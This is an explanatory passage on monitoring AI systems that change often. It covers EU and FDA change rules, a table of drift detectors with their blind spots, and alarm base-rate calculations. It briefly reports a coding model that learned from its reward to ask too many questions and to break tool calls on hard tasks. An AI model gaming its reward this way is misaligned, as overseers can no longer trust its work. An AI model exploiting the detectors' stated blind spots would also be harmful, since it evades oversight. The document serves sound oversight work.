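Regulators and researchers rarely see a platform's launch tests. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives regulators some access. It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the risks from their services, including their algorithms, every year and before deploying functionalities "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* notes that the companies must keep the supporting documents for three years and hand them over on request.

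As in the trading rules, a deliberate change triggers the extra assessment. If a recommender learns from its users' behaviour to favour clickbait, the company hasn't deployed a new functionality, so it might not examine the change until the annual assessment. Those assessments could also be more thorough. *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, examined how the second round of published reports, from November 2025, treated elections and public debate. It found no substantive progress since the first round, and the platforms still mainly attributed risks to "bad actors".

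Outsiders can also search public data for a change point, as economists did with German petrol prices. Before the US election of 2024, the Australian researchers Graham and Andrejevic compared the X account of Elon Musk, the platform's owner, with those of prominent political commentators. They found a structural break in engagement around 13 July, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump. According to Graham, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, likes by 186% and retweets by 238%, far more than for the other accounts. Republican-leaning accounts also gained more views than Democratic-leaning ones. The researchers suggested that X might have adjusted its algorithm.

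The date is much more convincing than the explanation. Musk endorsed Trump just after someone tried to assassinate Trump, so interest in politics and in Musk would have jumped that day under any algorithm. Infopackets' *X Boosted Elon Musk's Posts, Researchers Suggest* points out that engagement rose on all the political accounts, possibly because of the election. The sample was also small, with five commentators on each side, and Hindsight Is 365's *About the Project* questions how the researchers collected the data.

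Graham's percentages are some evidence that users had become more interested in Musk's posts. If views rose by 138% and retweets by 238%, each view led to about 42% more retweets than before (3.38/2.38 ≈ 1.42). Showing the posts to more people wouldn't by itself raise the number of retweets per view, although an algorithm might have raised it by finding a more receptive audience.

Even if the ranking did change, it may have done so without anyone at X deciding to change it. A recommender that learns from engagement would probably show more of Musk's posts once people began reacting to them more strongly, much as the short-video platform's recommender seems to have learned from the sleep campaign. X could test for a change in ranking by comparing users on its algorithmic feed with a random group on a chronological one, like Twitter's old holdback. Greater interest in Musk would raise engagement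 in both groups, whereas a change in ranking would mostly affect the group on the algorithmic feed. X would then have to check its records of code and model updates to find out whether an engineer or the recommender had made the change.

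## Combining detectors with approval when updates are frequent

Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, so a two-week launch test could span about 67 versions. An agent that rewrites its own memory has no versions unless somebody takes snapshots. An operator of either kind of system can approve every version, agree in advance how far the system may change, or let it change freely and roll it back when a monitor raises an alarm.

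### Approving every version

One version every five hours is about 1,750 a year. Reviewing each for two hours would take 3,500 hours, roughly the working year of two people. A large company could afford that, but if 1 version in 1,000 had picked up a bad habit, the reviewers would see fewer than two such versions a year and would probably get used to approving. Automated tests apply the same checks every time, and Cursor already runs them before each release, but monitoring is what revealed Composer's growing habit of asking questions.

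Customers of a hosted model can set up a similar gate. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that customers write a contract with a separate threshold for each kind of risk. A coding assistant might have to pass more than 95% of tests on database code, format all its structured output correctly and commit no security violations. An update that misses a threshold goes to a person for review. The gate can block an update only if the provider still offers the old version. If the provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name, the customer can only adjust its prompts or switch to another model.

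Chishti and colleagues tried this on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect a silent change in the provider's infrastructure, but results also varied between identical runs, so the failure could have been due to chance. They chose their thresholds by intuition and consider the right method an open problem. Even with a limit of zero violations, a model that commits violations 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 runs.

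### Agreeing a range of change in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical devices that need frequent updates. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it can submit a plan for future changes together with the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan has three parts:

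- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes, how often they will happen and whether software will make them automatically.
- The *modification protocol* sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the pass marks.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

In the December 2024 edition, FDA describes hypothetical software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to reduce false alarms if its sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. In one version, retraining changes neither the false-alarm rate nor the sensitivity, but the manufacturer notices that the software can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this ability. The example resembles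 a quiet change of strategy because the planned metrics did not reveal the new behaviour.

The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, even continuous ones, and suggests that manufacturers define explicit boundaries for them. Under the protocol, manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If a version fails for reasons related to the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version.

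Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for. There is also little experience with systems like Composer. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices then on the market as "locked", meaning they could not adapt after release. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that FDA does not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI.

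The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Recital 128 exempts changes in a system that keeps learning after release, but only if the provider determined those changes beforehand and the original assessment covered them.

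It is unclear how wide a range the exemption allows. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the original assessment. He also describes a hospital where one program scores patients' surgical risk and another uses that score to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. If an update within an approved plan improves the risk score for elderly patients, the ward program may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. An agreed range should therefore cover any outputs that other systems rely on.

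Schnurr sees a further gap for general-purpose agents, which may start contributing to a high-risk purpose, such as recruitment, that nobody deployed them for. The Act's rules on changes of purpose are written for cases where somebody chose the new purpose, so they fit this one badly.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Only one of the supporting technical standards had appeared by October 2026. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

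An operator can use the same idea without a regulator. For a coding assistant, the operator could allow any change in the weights as long as the editing rate on risky requests stays within 5 points of the reference version's and broken tool calls stay below 1%. But these limits cover only what somebody thought to measure. Before Composer learned to break its tool calls on hard tasks, people might not have thought to set a limit on broken calls.

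### Free change with automatic rollback

Letting the system change freely saves the most time and is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. Abbas and colleagues distinguish harms that an operator can put a price on, such as a mistaken refund, from those it should cap, such as disclosing sensitive personal data. Rollback suits the first kind much better, because it can't undo a disclosure.

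Restoring old weights also leaves the cause in place. If Cursor had gone back to an earlier Composer without fixing the reward, the next training cycles would probably have taught it to ask too many questions again. An automatic rollback should therefore also pause training until someone finds out what went wrong.

These designs work best together. The operator can let the system change within an agreed range, use software to check for signs that it has left that range, and require a person's approval for any change outside it.

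### What each detector covers

| Detector | Access needed | Routes of change covered | What an alarm means | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live action rates | Logs of current use | All four: training, provider updates, memory, and conversations or other agents | An action has become more or less common | Changes that affect few users |
| Test battery | Ability to send questions | Training and provider updates; memory if loaded | Answers to these questions have changed | Behaviour that the questions don't cover or that appears only outside tests |
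| Replay of real conversations | Recent conversations and a good imitation of the tools | Training and provider updates; memory if loaded | A listed behaviour is likely to become more or less common | Rare behaviour and strategies that take many turns |
| Policy fingerprint | Ability to send requests; for some methods, log-probabilities | Training and provider updates | Responses to a few inputs have changed, often harmlessly | Strategies that don't affect those inputs |
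| Activation reading | Weights | Training; memory if loaded | Internals have moved as they did in known bad runs | Traits that nobody chose to track |
| Model diffing | Weights or full token scores from both versions | Training | The update favours certain topics or themes | Broad training, which leaves faint traces |
| Removing carried state | Copies of the memory, conversation and prompts | Memory, conversations and other agents | The behaviour depends on the text removed | Lessons stored in several places |

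Live monitoring covers every route, so it should run all the time alongside the other methods. A customer of a closed model can use only its own logs, test questions, replays and fingerprints, plus any carried state it controls.

### From a quick reading to a decision

An operator that trains its own model can reserve the most resource-intensive methods for the versions that seem most likely to need them. The frequencies below come from the worked example in the next part.

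| Stage | Input | Cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick reading of every checkpoint | 115 neutral prompts for an activation reading, or about 1,000 requests for a tool-choice fingerprint | Little computing; usually under a dollar for the fingerprint | Software, at a threshold set in advance by the system's owner |
| Test battery, about 37 times a year | The same questions for the current and reference versions, under every reasoning setting | About 720 graded answers per run | Software, by a rule set in advance |
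| Model diffing and human review, about 3 times a year | Both versions' weights, the training data, reward records and samples of live use | Several days of skilled work | A reviewer from outside the training team recommends what to do |
| Freeze, roll back or re-approve | The reviewer's findings | Lost updates, or a new approval | The system's named owner |

The figure of 720 answers is based on 30 questions with six paraphrases each, two versions and two reasoning settings. Running that battery on every checkpoint would take about 1.26 million answers a year, compared with about 27,000 for flagged checkpoints only.

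Users stay on the previous version while the battery runs on the flagged checkpoint. If the battery takes less than five hours, a false alarm delays at most one release. If the battery confirms the change, training also stops. The reviewer starts with model diffing and then looks for a cause in the reward and the training data.

*Freezing* keeps the current version in service without further training, and suits a change that looks harmless but that nobody yet understands. *Rolling back* suits a harmful change, and should restore the old memory and system prompt as well as the old weights. *Re-approving* accepts the change and makes the new version the reference. In an emergency, staff on duty should be able to use a kill function, like those in trading, without waiting for a review.

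The quick reading will miss some changes, so the operator should also run the battery once a week, even without an alarm. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, similarly recommend that companies evaluate AI systems continuously and investigate when scores decline. A weekly battery probably won't test the version in which a habit began, but a habit that persists will still be there at the next test.

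A test becomes less reliable with frequent use. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning too much about it. If an operator adjusts the training each time the system fails the test battery, the system will gradually fit the questions. The operator should therefore keep some questions private and replace them regularly, as with fingerprints.

### How many alarms would be real

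Suppose that 1 version in 1,000 introduces a bad change. That figure is invented, because nobody has published a real one. Suppose also that the quick reading misses 1.8% of bad versions and flags 2.0% of good ones, the rates that Nghiem and colleagues reported for their seven-trait monitor. In a year with 1,750 versions:

- bad versions flagged: 1.75 × 0.982 ≈ 1.7
- good versions flagged: 1,748 × 0.020 ≈ 35

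Only about 1 alarm in 21 is real, even though the monitor is right about 98% of the time on both good and bad versions. Good versions are so much more common that false alarms on them far outnumber the real alarms.

Now suppose the test battery detects 80% of the bad versions it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the good ones:

- bad versions confirmed: 1.7 × 0.80 ≈ 1.4
- good versions confirmed: 35 × 0.05 ≈ 1.75

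About 44% of the confirmed alarms are real. The price is that the two stages together miss about 21% of bad versions, whereas the quick reading alone missed 1.8%. The result also depends heavily on the invented figure:

| Share of versions that are bad | Real alarms after the quick reading | Real alarms after the battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.7% | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 7% |

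These percentages help decide when a human review is worthwhile. If a review costs $2,000 and 4.7% of alarms are real, the review pays for itself only if catching a bad version prevents more than about $43,000 of harm. After the battery, that threshold falls to about $4,500.

The 44% figure holds only if the two tests err independently, and they may well not. A harmless update that changes the model's tone could shift both its activations and its answers. If the battery wrongly confirmed 30% of the first stage's false alarms instead of 5%, only about 12% of confirmed alarms would be real. A shared reference can have the same effect. If the reference version happened to score unusually well when the operator measured it, every later version will seem to have declined. The operator can avoid this by collecting fresh answers from the reference version each time.

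Successive versions aren't independent either, because each starts from the weights of the last. A harmless shift that sets off one alarm may set off the next ten, so the 35 false alarms could come from a handful of causes. Once a reviewer has explained one alarm, others with the same cause take much less work. Harmful behavior that persists across versions also gives the detectors several chances to catch it.

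The error rates come from models fine-tuned on narrow examples, so an operator should measure the rates for its own system. It can measure the false-alarm rate on approved versions, but to measure the miss rate it may have to deliberately make a copy of the system go wrong.

### Fixed and rolling references

Like a live monitor whose baseline moves with every update, a test battery that compares each version only with the one before will miss slow drift. Suppose every update lowers the share of good answers by 0.1 percentage points, and the battery has an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point fall. The table shows how likely it is to raise an alarm:

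| Updates since approval | Time at five hours each | Total fall | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 days | 1 point | 5% | 6% |
| 40 | 8 days | 4 points | 5% | 29% |
| 80 | 17 days | 8 points | 5% | 80% |
| 120 | 25 days | 12 points | 5% | 99% |

When each version is compared with the previous one, the chance of an alarm never rises above the false-alarm rate of 5%. At this pace, the share of good answers could fall from 100% to zero in about seven months without making an alarm any more likely. Comparing successive versions still helps date a sudden change, which is one reason to follow the FDA's advice to test against both.

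The operator eventually has to renew a fixed reference as intended improvements build up and the tools change. These renewals can bring slow drift back in larger steps. If each renewal may accept a 5-point decline, four renewals can add up to a 20-point decline. Keeping the original reference and limiting the total change from it prevents this.

Under FDA's rules, a manufacturer that seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to one with an authorised plan for changes must compare its device with the version FDA cleared before any of those changes. A modified version can be used for the comparison only after FDA has reviewed and cleared it in a new application.

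An AI operator could likewise renew the reference only after the new version has passed a full battery of tests and a human review. Renewal makes sense after a deliberate change that uses up much of the agreed range, or after a change of tools that stops the old reference from working properly. Renewing it in response to a run of unexplained alarms would be a mistake, because that would silence the alarms by approving whatever caused them.

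### Changes in mid-task

When an agent changes its strategy halfway through a task, no test battery can finish in time, so the operator has to rely on hard limits like the daily cap on refunds. Between tasks, the operator can treat a snapshot of the agent's memory as a checkpoint and run the same sequence with that memory loaded. If an alarm goes off during a task, the operator can stop the agent from writing to memory and give the rest of the work to a fresh copy with an approved memory.

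When agents keep a separate memory for each customer, there is much more to check. The FDA asks manufacturers to state whether an update will be the same on every device or differ between sites, and to justify any local differences. An operator with 10,000 customers may be running 10,000 slightly different agents. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, checking each agent once would produce about 200 false alarms. It is more practical to test whatever the agents share at every update, test a random sample of individual memories, and give priority to customers whose agents have begun to act differently from the rest.
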